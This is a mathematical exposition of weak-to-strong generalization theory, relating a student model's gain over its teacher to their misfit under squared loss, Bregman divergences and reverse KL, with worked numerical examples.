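# Misfit and gain in weak-to-strong generalization beyond squared loss: Bregman divergences, cross-entropy and reverse KL

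## Weak-to-strong training and the squared-loss result

Weak-to-strong generalization occurs when a machine-learning model outperforms the weaker model that supplied its training labels. The weaker model is the teacher and the stronger one is the student. The student is trained to reproduce the teacher's predictions, including their errors, without any true labels, yet it often ends up closer to the truth than the teacher. For squared loss, the usual loss for predicting a number, a theorem published in 2024 shows that the improvement is at least as large as the disagreement between student and teacher that remains after training. Classifiers are usually trained with cross-entropy instead, and how much of the theorem still holds then depends on the exact loss and on the set of functions that the student can represent.

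### The training setup

In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI introduced the setup as an analogy for a problem people may one day face, supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. To study this problem experimentally, they put a small model in the place of the human. They first finetuned a small pretrained model, the teacher, on true labels. The teacher then predicted labels for new examples, and a larger pretrained model, the student, trained on those predictions. The examples had to be new because the teacher's outputs on its own training data could leak the true labels. For the language tasks, Burns and colleagues split each dataset in half, trained the teacher on the first half and used its predictions on the second. The labels were soft, meaning that the student received the teacher's class probabilities (0.8 for "yes", say) and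 not just its preferred answer.

To score the student, they also trained the large model on true labels, used its performance as a ceiling, and measured what fraction of the gap between teacher and ceiling the student covered. On language benchmarks in 2023, GPT-4 trained on labels from a model of roughly GPT-2's ability typically covered about half the gap. Later results vary a great deal with the method and the models. In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), which used a pair of small open Qwen models, two researchers spent a week tuning known methods and covered 23% of the gap. AI agents then found a method that covered 97%, but the agents' best method brought no statistically significant improvement at production scale, on Claude Sonnet 4. Because results vary this much, it would help to know what the student's improvement consists of.

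The truth g, the teacher w and the student s are functions from inputs to predictions. A pretrained network converts an input into a long list of numbers, called its representation, and a small layer on top, called the head, converts that list into a prediction. The theory simplifies the student by keeping its representation fixed and training only the head, whereas Burns and colleagues finetuned whole models. The student's class is the set of functions it can reach by varying its head.

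A class of functions is convex if, for any members a and b and any weight λ between 0 and 1, it also contains the weighted average λa + (1 − λ)b. Linear heads that output a plain number form a convex class, because a weighted average of two linear heads is another linear head. Realizability is the assumption that the class contains the true function, so some setting of the head would make the student perfect. Training may not find that setting, and generally won't if the teacher is flawed.

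### The theorem for squared loss

Let d(a, b) be the squared difference between functions a and b, averaged over inputs. For a teacher w, a student s and a true function g, the teacher's error is d(w, g) and the student's error is d(s, g). The gain is the teacher's error minus the student's. The misfit is d(s, w), the disagreement between student and teacher that remains after training.

Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, proved the following. Suppose that the student's class is convex and contains the truth, and that s is the projection of the teacher onto the class, which is to say the member with the smallest d(s, w). Then

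d(s, g) ≤ d(w, g) − d(s, w),

or in words, student error ≤ teacher error − misfit. Moving the terms around gives gain ≥ misfit.

The theorem places no condition on the teacher, which may be any function. It bounds the gain, which requires true labels to measure, by the misfit, which can be computed from the two models' outputs. The misfit is also the training loss, so training shrinks the quantity that guarantees the improvement. The guarantee comes from the misfit that remains when the student's class does not contain the teacher's function. A student flexible enough to copy its teacher exactly has zero misfit and zero gain, which matches a remark by Burns and colleagues that fitting the weak labels on unlimited data should end in perfect imitation.

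The inequality has a geometric explanation. If we treat each function as a point and d as squared distance, then w, s and g form a triangle, and the inequality depends on the angle at s. If the angle is right, Pythagoras gives d(w, g) = d(w, s) + d(s, g), so gain equals misfit. If it is obtuse, d(w, g) is larger than this sum, so gain exceeds misfit. The angle cannot be acute. The class is convex and contains both s and g, so it also contains the straight path between them. If the angle were acute, the first steps from s along that path would lead closer to w, which is impossible because s is already the closest point in the class to w.

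### Example A

Example A illustrates the triangle with two equally likely inputs, both with a true value of 0.7. The teacher outputs 0.5 on the first input and 0.8 on the second. The student can output only the same value for both inputs, as if its representation did not distinguish them.

Under squared loss, the constant that best fits the teacher's outputs is their mean, 0.65. The teacher's error is (0.2² + 0.1²)/2 = 0.025. The student differs from the truth by 0.05 on each input, so its error is 0.05² = 0.0025, and the gain is 0.025 − 0.0025 = 0.0225. The student differs from the teacher by 0.15 on each input, so the misfit is also 0.15² = 0.0225.

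The equality follows from the Pythagorean theorem. With two inputs, every function is a point in a plane, and the constant functions form the diagonal. The student at (0.65, 0.65) is the foot of the perpendicular from the teacher at (0.5, 0.8) to the diagonal. The truth at (0.7, 0.7) lies further along the diagonal, so the three points form a right triangle with the right angle at the student. The teacher makes two kinds of mistake. Its outputs are too low by 0.05 on average, and it gives different outputs for two inputs that should have the same one. The student inherits all of the first mistake but cannot express the second, and the misfit is the size of the second.

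Changing the set of constants that the student may output shows what each assumption contributes. The truth and the teacher stay as before.

| Constants available to the student | Student's output | Student error | Gain | Misfit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any | 0.65 | 0.0025 | 0.0225 | 0.0225 |
| 0.68 and above | 0.68 | 0.0004 | 0.0246 | 0.0234 |
| 0.60 and below | 0.60 | 0.0100 | 0.0150 | 0.0250 |
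| Only 0.61 and 0.70 | 0.61 | 0.0081 | 0.0169 | 0.0241 |

If the class consists of the constants from 0.68 upward, the student is at the edge of the class, the angle is obtuse, and the gain is larger than the misfit. The misfit is larger than the gain if the class consists of the constants up to 0.60, which do not include the truth, or of only 0.61 and 0.70, which include the truth but do not form a convex class.

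In the last two cases the student still beats its teacher, but only by luck. Suppose the student could output either the truth or the pair (0.32, 0.88), and nothing between them. The pair's squared distance from the teacher is 0.0194 and the truth's is 0.025, so training would select the pair. Its error against the truth is 0.0884, more than three times the teacher's.

### How closely gain follows misfit

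In practice, the function class rarely contains the true function, and the student trains on a finite sample. Charikar and colleagues therefore proved a second version with error terms, for functions with bounded outputs. If the best function in the class has squared distance ε from the true function and the student trains on n labelled examples, the inequality holds with high probability, up to one term of order √ε and others that shrink like n^(−1/4). These rates are slow; for example, halving the sampling terms takes sixteen times as much data.

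Their experimental results were tighter than these rates. In a synthetic test, they drew the true representation from a randomly initialized neural network, pretrained a two-layer network as the teacher's representation and an eight-layer network as the student's, and ran weak-to-strong training on 100 new regression tasks. Gain and misfit were nearly equal, whether the student started from the true representation or had to learn one. They were also nearly equal when a nonlinear function such as a sigmoid followed the linear head, which makes the class non-convex. Convexity is sufficient for the result, but removing it made little difference in these tests.

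On real data the match is looser. Charikar and colleagues trained a 12-layer transformer to predict physical properties of molecules, using various 2-layer transformers as teachers. For a dataset on lipophilicity (how readily a compound dissolves in fats), they compare the student's measured error with the theorem's ceiling, which is the teacher's error minus the misfit. With all eight teachers, the measured error exceeds the ceiling by between 0.04 and 0.17, on errors of about 1.1 to 1.2. On a solubility dataset, the ceiling is negative for several teachers, although a squared error cannot be negative. Charikar and colleagues acknowledge that the error terms are clearly not small there.

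The ceiling was still useful for ranking students. The student with the lowest value of teacher error minus misfit was the best one on two of the three molecular datasets and a middling one on the third. Ranking students this way requires true labels to compute the teacher's error.

A further experiment shows the main weakness of misfit as a measure of gain. Charikar and colleagues swapped the two roles, so that the network with the better representation taught the one with the worse. The teacher's labels were now nearly correct, so any failure to copy them added error. The plots mirrored the originals, with the misfit equal to the amount by which the student was worse than its teacher. A given misfit can therefore mean a gain or a loss of the same size, and the two models' outputs alone are not enough to tell which. That depends on realizability, which can't be checked without the ground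 truth. Model size is not a reliable guide either. When the researchers cut the pretraining data to five tasks of 250 examples each, the smaller network learned the better representation and the larger student did worse than its teacher.

Xu, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition*, raise the related objection that this style of analysis assumes realizability without explaining why a larger student is usually necessary. The objection is fair, because the theorem accounts for the student's strength only by assuming that its function class contains the true function.

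### Cross-entropy and KL divergence

A classifier outputs a probability for each class, and its usual loss is not squared error. Three quantities are needed. For probability lists p and q over the same classes, with natural logarithms,

entropy: H(p) = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

cross-entropy: CE(p, q) = −Σ pᵢ log qᵢ

KL divergence: KL(p‖q) = Σ pᵢ log(pᵢ/qᵢ)

Entropy measures how uncertain p is. It is zero when one class has probability 1 and largest when all classes are equally likely. Cross-entropy is the average penalty for predicting q when the classes occur with probabilities p. The penalty for each outcome is minus the logarithm of the probability q gave it. KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence is the part of the average penalty due to q differing from p. It is zero only if q equals p.

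Splitting the logarithm in the KL formula gives Σ pᵢ log pᵢ − Σ pᵢ log qᵢ, which is −H(p) + CE(p, q). Hence

CE(p, q) = KL(p‖q) + H(p).

When the truth g comes first, the term H(g) does not involve the model, so cross-entropy to the truth and KL to the truth differ by a constant, which cancels when two models are compared. Mulgund and Pabbaraju (2025) use this step in *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* to turn results about KL into results about cross-entropy. In Example A, read as a yes-or-no task in which the numbers are probabilities of "yes", the truth of 0.7 has entropy 0.611. The teacher's prediction of 0.5 has cross-entropy 0.693 and KL 0.082, and its prediction of 0.8 has cross-entropy 0.639 and KL 0.028. The two predictions differ by 0.054 on either measure.

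The identity also applies to training. When the teacher's soft labels are the first argument, H(w) is fixed, so minimizing standard cross-entropy is the same as minimizing KL(w‖s), as Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025) note in *Revisiting Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Theory and Practice*. If the student were the first argument, the extra term would be H(s), which changes as the student learns, and the two losses would no longer be equivalent.

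### Two directions of distance

Charikar and colleagues left classification open. They expected the general idea to carry over, but noted that in their regression setting the projection can only move the student toward the truth, so all of the misfit counts as improvement. They suggested that in classification the kind of disagreement may matter as well as the amount.

One obstacle to extending the theorem to KL divergence is that KL is not symmetric. Squared distance is symmetric, so the theorem's misfit term is the same whether it is written d(s, w) or d(w, s). Suppose a teacher gives "yes" a probability of 0.5 and a student gives it 0.99. The squared difference is 0.24 in either order, but KL(w‖s) is 1.61 and KL(s‖w) is 0.64. As the student's probability approaches 1, KL(w‖s) grows without limit, while KL(s‖w) never exceeds log 2, about 0.69. KL(w‖s) therefore penalizes a student much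 more heavily than KL(s‖w) does for being confident where its teacher is not.

The two directions of KL divergence therefore give different closest students to the teacher and different values for the misfit. Standard cross-entropy training minimizes KL(w‖s). Squared distance and KL are both Bregman divergences, for which a version of the Pythagorean argument still holds, but only if the student is in the correct argument of the divergence being minimized.

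## A general inequality for Bregman divergences

The squared-loss theorem carries over to a whole family of losses, the Bregman divergences. Each of them comes from a convex function and measures the gap between that function and one of its tangents. Let ψ be a differentiable, strictly convex function, so that its graph curves upward with no straight stretches. Draw the tangent to the graph at y and follow it to x. The tangent lies below the graph there, and the divergence is the height of the gap:

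D(x, y) = ψ(x) − ψ(y) − ⟨∇ψ(y), x − y⟩.

The function ψ is called the generator of the divergence. Its gradient ∇ψ(y) is the slope of the graph at y, and the angle brackets stand for the dot product, which is ordinary multiplication for single numbers. The gap is zero if x equals y and positive otherwise. Lev Bregman introduced the construction in 1967 in work on convex optimization.

With ψ(x) = x², the formula gives x² − y² − 2y(x − y), which is (x − y)². Setting ψ to negative entropy gives KL divergence. For a yes-or-no prediction, the graph of negative entropy has height −0.693 and slope zero at 0.5, so the tangent there is horizontal. At 0.7 the graph has height −0.611, which is 0.082 above the tangent, and this gap is KL(0.7‖0.5).

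| Loss | Generator ψ(x) | Gradient ∇ψ(x) | Divergence D(x, y) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared loss | x² | 2x | (x − y)² |
| KL, two classes | x log x + (1 − x) log(1 − x) | log(x/(1 − x)) | KL(x‖y) |
| Logistic loss | log(1 + eˣ) | σ(x) = eˣ/(1 + eˣ) | KL(σ(y)‖σ(x)) |
| Itakura–Saito | −log x | −1/x | x/y − log(x/y) − 1 |

The gradient for KL is the log-odds of x. The sigmoid function σ converts log-odds back into a probability, so the logistic loss takes log-odds as its inputs. With more than two classes, the generator of KL is Σ pᵢ log pᵢ, and the gradient lists the log-odds of each class against a reference class. The Itakura–Saito divergence compares positive quantities by their ratio, and engineers use it in sound processing. Nielsen, Boissonnat and Nock (2007) list all four divergences in *Bregman Voronoi Diagrams*, but they call the KL row "logistic loss" and the row below it "dual logistic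 loss". The corresponding table in Mulgund and Pabbaraju mistakenly gives the Itakura–Saito gradient as 1/x instead of −1/x.

Every Bregman divergence is convex in x, because for a fixed y it equals ψ(x) plus a linear function of x, but it need not be convex in y. Swapping x and y also generally changes its value. Nielsen and colleagues prove that D is symmetric only if the second derivative of ψ is constant, which is true only of squared loss among the four losses in the table.

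All of this still holds when we average over inputs. If f assigns a prediction to every input, the average of ψ(f) is a convex function of f, and the Bregman divergence it generates is the average of D over inputs. We can therefore treat a whole function as a point. From here on, D(s, w) and the angle brackets denote averages over inputs.

### The dual identity

Strict convexity makes the slope of ψ different at every point, so we can identify a point by its slope. For KL this means describing a probability by its log-odds, such as 0.847 for a probability of 0.7. The Legendre dual of ψ, written ψ*, is a convex function of slopes whose own gradient converts slopes back into points. Its value at the slope of y is

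ψ*(∇ψ(y)) = ⟨y, ∇ψ(y)⟩ − ψ(y).

Substituting this into the definition of the divergence gives

D_ψ(x, y) = ψ(x) + ψ*(∇ψ(y)) − ⟨x, ∇ψ(y)⟩.

If we start instead from the generator ψ* and the two slopes in reverse order, we arrive at the same three terms. Hence

D_ψ(x, y) = D_ψ*(∇ψ(y), ∇ψ(x)).

If we replace both points by their slopes, swap their order and switch to the dual generator, the divergence does not change. The KL and logistic rows of the table are duals of each other. For example, the KL divergence of 0.7 from 0.5 is 0.082, and the logistic divergence of 0 (the log-odds of 0.5) from 0.847 (the log-odds of 0.7) is also 0.082. Itakura–Saito is its own dual, because applying the map −1/x twice returns x.

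The identity explains why the two directions of KL are easy to confuse for classifiers. A linear head produces log-odds, but users read probabilities, and switching between the two moves the student from one argument of the divergence to the other.

### The three-point identity

The proof for squared loss used a triangle with the teacher w, the student s and the truth g at its corners. Bregman divergences have no angles in the ordinary sense, but they satisfy an identity that does the same job. We write out the three divergences between the corners:

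D(g, w) = ψ(g) − ψ(w) − ⟨∇ψ(w), g − w⟩

D(g, s) = ψ(g) − ψ(s) − ⟨∇ψ(s), g − s⟩

D(s, w) = ψ(s) − ψ(w) − ⟨∇ψ(w), s − w⟩

If we subtract the last two lines from the top one, every term in ψ cancels. The two products with ∇ψ(w) combine into −⟨∇ψ(w), g − s⟩, because (g − w) − (s − w) is g − s. What remains is

D(g, w) = D(g, s) + D(s, w) + ⟨∇ψ(s) − ∇ψ(w), g − s⟩.

This holds for any three points. *Re-examination of Bregman functions and new properties of their divergences* (Reem, Reich and De Pierro, 2018) attributes it to Chen and Teboulle and notes that for squared distance it is the cosine rule. With ψ(x) = x², the last term is 2⟨s − w, g − s⟩, which is zero if the angle at s is right, positive if it is obtuse and negative if it is acute. For other generators, the sign of the last term plays the role of the angle.

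### Proof of the inequality

Suppose s is the projection of w onto the student's class, meaning the member with the smallest D(s, w). The squared-loss argument still works, in four steps.

1. Realizability puts g in the student's class, and s is already in it. Convexity then puts the whole straight path between them in the class, so s + t(g − s) is a member for every t between 0 and 1.

2. No member of the class has a smaller divergence to w than s has. As t grows from zero, D(s + t(g − s), w) therefore cannot start by falling, and its derivative at t = 0 is at least zero.

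3. In D(x, w), only the terms ψ(x) and −⟨∇ψ(w), x⟩ depend on x, so the gradient with respect to x is ∇ψ(x) − ∇ψ(w). The derivative along the path is the dot product of this gradient, taken at s, with the direction g − s. Step 2 therefore means that ⟨∇ψ(s) − ∇ψ(w), g − s⟩ ≥ 0.

4. The left side of this inequality is the last term of the three-point identity. Since it is not negative, D(g, w) ≥ D(g, s) + D(s, w).

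Moving D(s, w) to the other side gives D(g, s) ≤ D(g, w) − D(s, w), the same form as for squared loss.

The proof uses both assumptions in step 1. Realizability is needed only so that g can be the endpoint of the path. The same steps work for any other member f of the class and give D(f, s) ≤ D(f, w) − D(s, w). This holds even if the truth lies outside the class, but the inequality may then fail for the truth itself.

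Gain equals misfit exactly when the last term of the identity is zero. That term is always zero if the class is affine, meaning that it contains the whole line through any two of its members. The path from g to s then continues past s within the class, and since s is the minimizer, the divergence cannot fall in that direction either, so the derivative must be zero. *Coherence Mechanisms for Provable Self-Improvement* (2025) contains a general proof of this equality and traces the KL version to work by Csiszár in 1975.

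### The student's place in the two losses

Mulgund and Pabbaraju applied the inequality to weak-to-strong training in their Theorem 4.1, published at ICML 2025. In its exact form, the theorem is as follows. Suppose that the student's class is convex and contains the truth g, and that s minimizes D(s, w) over the class. Then

D(g, s) ≤ D(g, w) − D(s, w).

The student is the first argument of the training loss D(s, w) and the second argument of the evaluation loss D(g, s). The order makes no difference for squared loss, but it matters for KL. The theorem covers a student that trains on KL(s‖w), whereas standard cross-entropy training minimizes KL(w‖s).

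Step 3 depends on the order of the arguments. If the student minimizes D(w, s) instead, the gradient with respect to s is the second derivative of ψ, evaluated at s, times (s − w). For squared loss this is 2(s − w), which equals ∇ψ(s) − ∇ψ(w). For other generators the two expressions differ, and the first-order condition no longer guarantees the sign of the last term in the three-point identity.

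Example A shows the effect with the Itakura–Saito divergence if we treat the numbers simply as positive quantities. The teacher outputs 0.5 on one input and 0.8 on the other, and the student can output any constant. For every Bregman divergence, as Xu and colleagues recall, the constant that minimizes the average D(w, s) is the ordinary mean of the teacher's outputs, here 0.65. To find the constant that minimizes the average D(s, w), we average the slopes at the teacher's outputs and convert the result back to an output. The slopes are −2 and −1.25, which average to −1.625, so the student outputs 1/1.625, or about 0.615.

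| Training loss | Student's output | Misfit D(s, w) | Gain if the truth is 0.7 | Gain if the truth is 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D(s, w), student first | 0.615 | 0.0274 | 0.0274 | 0.0274 |
| D(w, s), student second | 0.650 | 0.0289 | 0.0332 | 0.0246 |

The constants form an affine class, so when the student is the first argument of the divergence, the gain equals the misfit whatever the true constant is. When the student is the second argument, the gain can be larger or smaller than the misfit. It is larger when the true constant is 0.7 only because this student's value, 0.65, happens to be closer to 0.7 than the other student's, 0.615. Both students beat the teacher in both cases, but only the one trained on D(s, w) is guaranteed to do so.

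### The assumptions

The full theorem allows for imperfect training, and its assumptions are realizability, convexity and a condition called sequential consistency. The teacher may again be any function, with the technical restriction that the predictions of all three functions must lie in the interior of the region where ψ is defined. For KL, this rules out probabilities of exactly 0 or 1, where the log-odds are infinite.

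Realizability ensures that the end of the path is in the class, and convexity keeps the rest of the path there. Convexity also ensures that there is at most one projection. If two different members tied for the smallest divergence to w, their average would also be a member, and since D is strictly convex in its first argument, the average would have a smaller divergence than either. Convexity is a restrictive assumption for classifiers, because the probabilities that a sigmoid or softmax head can produce generally do not form a convex class, even though the log-odds do.

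A projection may still fail to exist. Among the constants strictly below 0.6, for example, none is closest to a teacher that always outputs 0.7, since we can always find one nearer to 0.6. Even when a projection exists, an optimizer usually stops a little short of it. Mulgund and Pabbaraju therefore require only that the student's training loss be within some δ of the lowest value that the class can approach, and they add an error term ε to the inequality. For any ε above zero, there is a δ above zero small enough that

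D(g, s) ≤ D(g, w) − D(s, w) + ε.

The proof uses the Pythagorean inequality a second time. Let p be the projection onto the class with its boundary included, and let s be the trained student. Substituting s for g gives D(s, p) ≤ D(s, w) − D(p, w). The right side is the student's excess training loss, so a student with almost optimal training loss has a small divergence from p. Sequential consistency is the condition that, for a fixed y, x must approach y whenever D(x, y) approaches zero. It ensures that the student's predictions are close to those of p, and by continuity the student's misfit and error are also close to those of p.

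For a fixed y and a finite number of dimensions, strict convexity implies sequential consistency. On a small sphere around y, the divergence has a positive minimum, and convexity keeps it at least that large everywhere outside the sphere, so it can approach zero only if x approaches y. Reem and colleagues use a stronger version of sequential consistency, in which y may also vary within a bounded set, and show that the generator of Itakura–Saito satisfies it. For KL, Pinsker's inequality gives an explicit rate, since it states that the absolute differences between two probability distributions add up to at most √(2 KL). For example, if the KL divergence between two yes-or-no predictions is 0.0002, their probabilities of "yes" differ by at most 0.01.

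Xu and colleagues object that the theorem provides no formula for ε, so a user cannot tell when it is small enough to ignore. The table above gives an idea of its size. Suppose the student should have minimized D(s, w) but stopped at 0.650 instead of 0.615. Its training loss is only 0.0015 too high, but if the truth is 0.6, the gain falls short of the misfit by 0.0043. The shortfall can be larger than the excess training loss because, close to the projection, the shortfall is roughly proportional to the student's distance from the projection, while the excess loss is proportional to the square of that distance. To halve the shortfall, the optimizer must therefore cut the excess loss to about a quarter.

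The δ in Theorem 4.1 refers to the average loss over all inputs, not over a training sample, so a student that fits a small sample of teacher labels perfectly may still fail the theorem's near-minimization condition. Unlike the second version of Charikar and colleagues' squared-loss theorem, Theorem 4.1 has no terms for sampling error or for a true function outside the class.

Mulgund and Pabbaraju also assume finite support, meaning that only finitely many inputs can occur. A function is then a finite list of numbers, and the calculus in the proof needs no extra justification. The assumption also lets them bound the divergence at each input using the average. If the rarest input has probability q and the average divergence is at most qδ, then the divergence at every input is at most δ. With a million equally likely inputs, training would have to bring the average divergence down to a millionth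 of δ, so this argument is useful only for showing that a suitable δ exists. In an appendix, they outline how to remove the assumption. Sequential consistency must then hold for the averaged divergence, which is no longer automatic, but for KL it still follows from Pinsker's inequality. The exact inequality, which applies when the student is the projection, does not depend on q.

### Limits of the guarantee

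As with squared loss, the inequality guarantees a gain only if the misfit is positive. If the student's class contains the teacher's function, the student copies it and gains nothing, however strong the student's representation is.

If we enlarge the student's class, the smallest available D(s, w) falls or stays the same, and so does the guaranteed gain. In the affine case, the actual gain does too, because it equals the misfit. The student therefore benefits from a class that contains the truth and excludes as many of the teacher's errors as possible.

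A large misfit alone also does not imply a gain, because the theorem applies only to a student at or near the minimum of its training loss. In the Itakura–Saito version of Example A, an untrained student that always outputs 0.95 has a misfit of 0.137, five times that of the trained student. If the truth is 0.7, the untrained student's error is 0.042, worse than the teacher's 0.036. Stopping training early to preserve disagreement therefore does not guarantee a larger gain.

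The gain is a reduction in loss, and accuracy can fall even when the loss improves. Consider three equally likely inputs for which the true probability of "yes" is always 0.6. The teacher outputs 0.6, 0.6 and 0.1, and the student can output any constant. Under squared loss, the student outputs the mean of the teacher's labels, 0.433. The average squared error falls from 0.083 for the teacher to 0.028 for the student, and the gain equals the misfit. But the teacher's one bad label has pulled the student's output below 0.5, so the student answers "no" on every input and is right only 40% of the time. The teacher answers "yes" on two of the three inputs, so its accuracy is 53%. Mulgund and Pabbaraju expect accuracy to improve along with the loss in practice, since the two usually go together, but they state that the theorem does not guarantee it.

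We can estimate the misfit on held-out inputs without true labels, but interpreting the estimate as a gain still requires realizability. Suppose the teacher in the Itakura–Saito example is exactly right, so the true values are 0.5 and 0.8. The constant student still outputs 0.615 with a misfit of 0.0274, but the teacher's error is now zero and the student's is 0.0289.

A small set of true labels can expose some failures. Because the student's error cannot be negative, the misfit cannot exceed the teacher's error if the theorem's assumptions hold and the minimization is exact. If the misfit does exceed it, as with several teachers in Charikar and colleagues' solubility experiment, and sampling noise cannot explain the excess, then the truth is outside the student's class, the class is not convex, or training has not reached the minimum. Passing this test proves much less, because a poor teacher's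 error is large, and even a large misfit can be smaller than it whether or not the student's class contains the truth.

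## Training with reverse KL and reverse cross-entropy

If we take KL as the Bregman divergence, the general inequality becomes a guarantee for classifiers. The student must minimize reverse KL, KL(s‖w), in which its own probabilities come first. If its class is convex and contains the truth, then KL(g‖s) ≤ KL(g‖w) − KL(s‖w). Adding the truth's entropy H(g) to both sides turns the two errors into cross-entropies:

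CE(g, s) ≤ CE(g, w) − KL(s‖w).

This is Corollary 4.2 of Mulgund and Pabbaraju. Pinsker's inequality implies sequential consistency, so the only remaining assumptions are realizability and convexity. Mulgund and Pabbaraju state the corollary for binary classification and extend it to more classes, with minor changes, in an appendix. Yao and colleagues independently proved the same inequality (Theorem 2 in their Findings of ACL 2025 paper).

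Mulgund and Pabbaraju studied this loss because it makes their geometric argument hold. They admit that the choice may look counterintuitive, since ordinary supervised training puts the labels in the loss's first argument. Yao and colleagues studied it because they were worried that forward KL makes a student spread its probability over every class that its teacher gives some probability, including wrong ones. Reverse KL instead heavily penalizes the student for giving probability to a class that has almost none under the teacher.

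The truth g in the inequality is the conditional probability of each class given the input, which nobody observes directly, but the gain can still be estimated from a test set with true labels. A model's average cross-entropy loss on that set estimates its cross-entropy to g, so the teacher's average loss minus the student's estimates the gain.

Reverse KL also restricts the labels a teacher can supply. If the teacher gives a class zero probability, KL(s‖w) is infinite for every student that gives that class any probability. We therefore can't train on hard labels rounded from the teacher's soft ones unless we first move them slightly away from 0 and 1. Standard cross-entropy works with hard labels as they are.

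### Example A with reverse KL

In Example A, the truth is 0.7 on both inputs, the teacher outputs 0.5 and 0.8, and the student can output any constant. When the student is the first argument of the loss, it averages the teacher's slopes, as in the Itakura–Saito version. For KL, these slopes are log-odds. The teacher's log-odds are 0 and 1.386, which average to 0.693, or log 2, so the student's odds are 2 to 1 and it outputs a probability of 2/3.

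| | Input 1 (teacher 0.5) | Input 2 (teacher 0.8) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher's excess loss, KL(g‖w) | 0.0823 | 0.0282 | 0.0552 |
| Student's excess loss, KL(g‖s) | 0.0025 | 0.0025 | 0.0025 |
| Gain | 0.0797 | 0.0256 | 0.0527 |
| Misfit, KL(s‖w) | 0.0566 | 0.0487 | 0.0527 |

Training removes about 95% of the teacher's excess loss, and the average gain equals the average misfit. But the gain is larger than the misfit on the first input and about half the misfit on the second. The theorem is about averages, so a large misfit on a particular input is not evidence that the student improved there.

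Averaging log-odds is the same as taking geometric means of the teacher's probabilities and rescaling them to add up to 1. For "yes" the geometric mean is √(0.5 × 0.8) = 0.6325, and for "no" it is √(0.5 × 0.2) = 0.3162, which again gives odds of 2 to 1. Before rescaling, the two means add up to 0.9487, and the misfit is −ln(0.9487) = 0.0527. The sum would be 1, and the misfit 0, only if the teacher gave the same prediction on both inputs, so the misfit here measures how much the teacher's predictions vary when they should not.

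As with Itakura–Saito, the gain would be the same for any other true constant.

### A proof by small steps

Mulgund and Pabbaraju derive the corollary from the Pythagorean inequality for Bregman divergences. Yao and colleagues work directly with the formula for KL. They take the student s that minimizes KL(s‖w) and move a small fraction t of the way toward the truth, to s + t(g − s). As in the Bregman proof, this point is in the class, so its training loss cannot be lower than the student's. Expanding the loss in powers of t gives

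KL(s + t(g − s)‖w) = KL(s‖w) + tA + ½t²B + smaller terms,

where A = Σ (gᵢ − sᵢ) log(sᵢ/wᵢ) and B = Σ (gᵢ − sᵢ)²/sᵢ, both averaged over inputs.

B is never negative, so the second-order term cannot lower the loss. But that term shrinks with t², while the first-order term shrinks only in proportion to t. If A were negative, the first-order term would dominate for a small enough step, and the loss would fall below its minimum. That is impossible, so A ≥ 0.

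A is the difference between two sums. The first, Σ gᵢ log(sᵢ/wᵢ), equals CE(g, w) − CE(g, s), which is the gain. The second, Σ sᵢ log(sᵢ/wᵢ), equals KL(s‖w), which is the misfit. So A is the gain minus the misfit, and the theorem follows.

The argument requires the student to have reached the minimum of the training loss. Suppose the student in Example A stopped at 0.60 instead. Its gain is 0.0336 and its misfit KL(s‖w) is 0.0624, so A is −0.0288. A step with t = 0.1 takes it to 0.61. The first-order term lowers the training loss by 0.0029 and the second-order term raises it by only 0.0002, so 0.61 fits the teacher better and 0.60 cannot be the minimizer.

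A is also the last term of the three-point identity for KL, so the two proofs use the same first-order condition. The small-step proof doesn't require the theory of Bregman divergences, but the Bregman proof covers many more losses.

### Finite data and a truth outside the class

Theorem 2 assumes that the class contains the truth exactly and that the student minimizes the average over all inputs. Yao and colleagues relax both assumptions in their Theorem 3, which has the form

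CE(g, s) ≤ CE(g, w) − KL(s‖w) + O(√ε) + O(√(C/n)) + O(√(log(1/δ)/n)).

The bound holds with probability at least 1 − δ when the student trains on n examples labelled by the teacher. The class must still be convex, and the set of probabilities that an ordinary softmax head can produce generally is not. The three added terms make up the residual, the amount by which the gain may fall short of the misfit.

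In the first term, ε is the KL divergence between the truth and the closest function in the student's class. It measures what the student could not learn even from perfect labels. We can see its effect in Example A by letting the truth differ between the inputs, which a constant student cannot express. The student depends only on the teacher, so it still outputs 2/3 with a misfit KL(s‖w) of 0.0527. In the table, ε is KL(g‖f), where f is the closest constant and equals 0.70 in every row.

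| True probabilities | ε | Gain | Gain minus misfit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 and 0.70 | 0 | 0.0527 | 0 |
| 0.675 and 0.725 | 0.0015 | 0.0354 | −0.0173 |
| 0.65 and 0.75 | 0.0060 | 0.0180 | −0.0347 |
| 0.62 and 0.78 | 0.0154 | −0.0028 | −0.0555 |

The shortfall doubles when ε quadruples from the second row to the third, so no better proof could remove the square root from the theorem. A small violation of realizability can therefore cause a comparatively large shortfall. In the last row, the best constant has an excess loss of only 0.0154, yet the student is slightly worse than its teacher. The direction of the violation also matters. If the true probabilities were 0.75 and 0.65, the gain would exceed the misfit by 0.0347, because they would then vary in the opposite direction to the teacher's predictions.

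The second term accounts for overfitting. C measures the complexity of the student's class, meaning how easily its members can fit accidental patterns in a sample. The third term accounts for random variation in which sample is drawn. Here δ is the probability that the bound fails, not the optimization slack of Theorem 4.1. Cutting δ from 5% to 0.1% makes the third term only about one and a half times as large.

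Both sampling terms halve when n quadruples, whereas halving the corresponding terms in Charikar and colleagues' squared-loss theorem takes sixteen times as much data. To see why the faster rate is possible, suppose the class contains the truth and the student exactly minimizes its loss on the n training inputs. Theorem 2 then applies to the empirical distribution of those inputs with no error term, so the gain on them is at least the misfit. Only the move to new inputs adds error, because the averages of CE(g, s), CE(g, w) and KL(s‖w) over the sample differ from their averages over all inputs. These differences typically shrink like 1/√n.

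The constants hidden in the O-notation depend on γ, the smallest probability that the models may output. A lower limit is necessary because the logarithm is unbounded and steep near zero. Raising a probability from 0.500 to 0.501 changes its logarithm by 0.002, but raising it from 0.001 to 0.002 changes it by 0.69. At a probability of γ the slope is 1/γ, and this factor appears in one of the error terms in the appendix of Yao and colleagues, √(2ε)/γ. They use γ = 0.001 elsewhere in the appendix. With that value and ε = 0.0001, the term is 14, so the bound, taken literally, is uninformative, because cross-entropy cannot exceed 6.9 when all predicted probabilities are at least 0.001.

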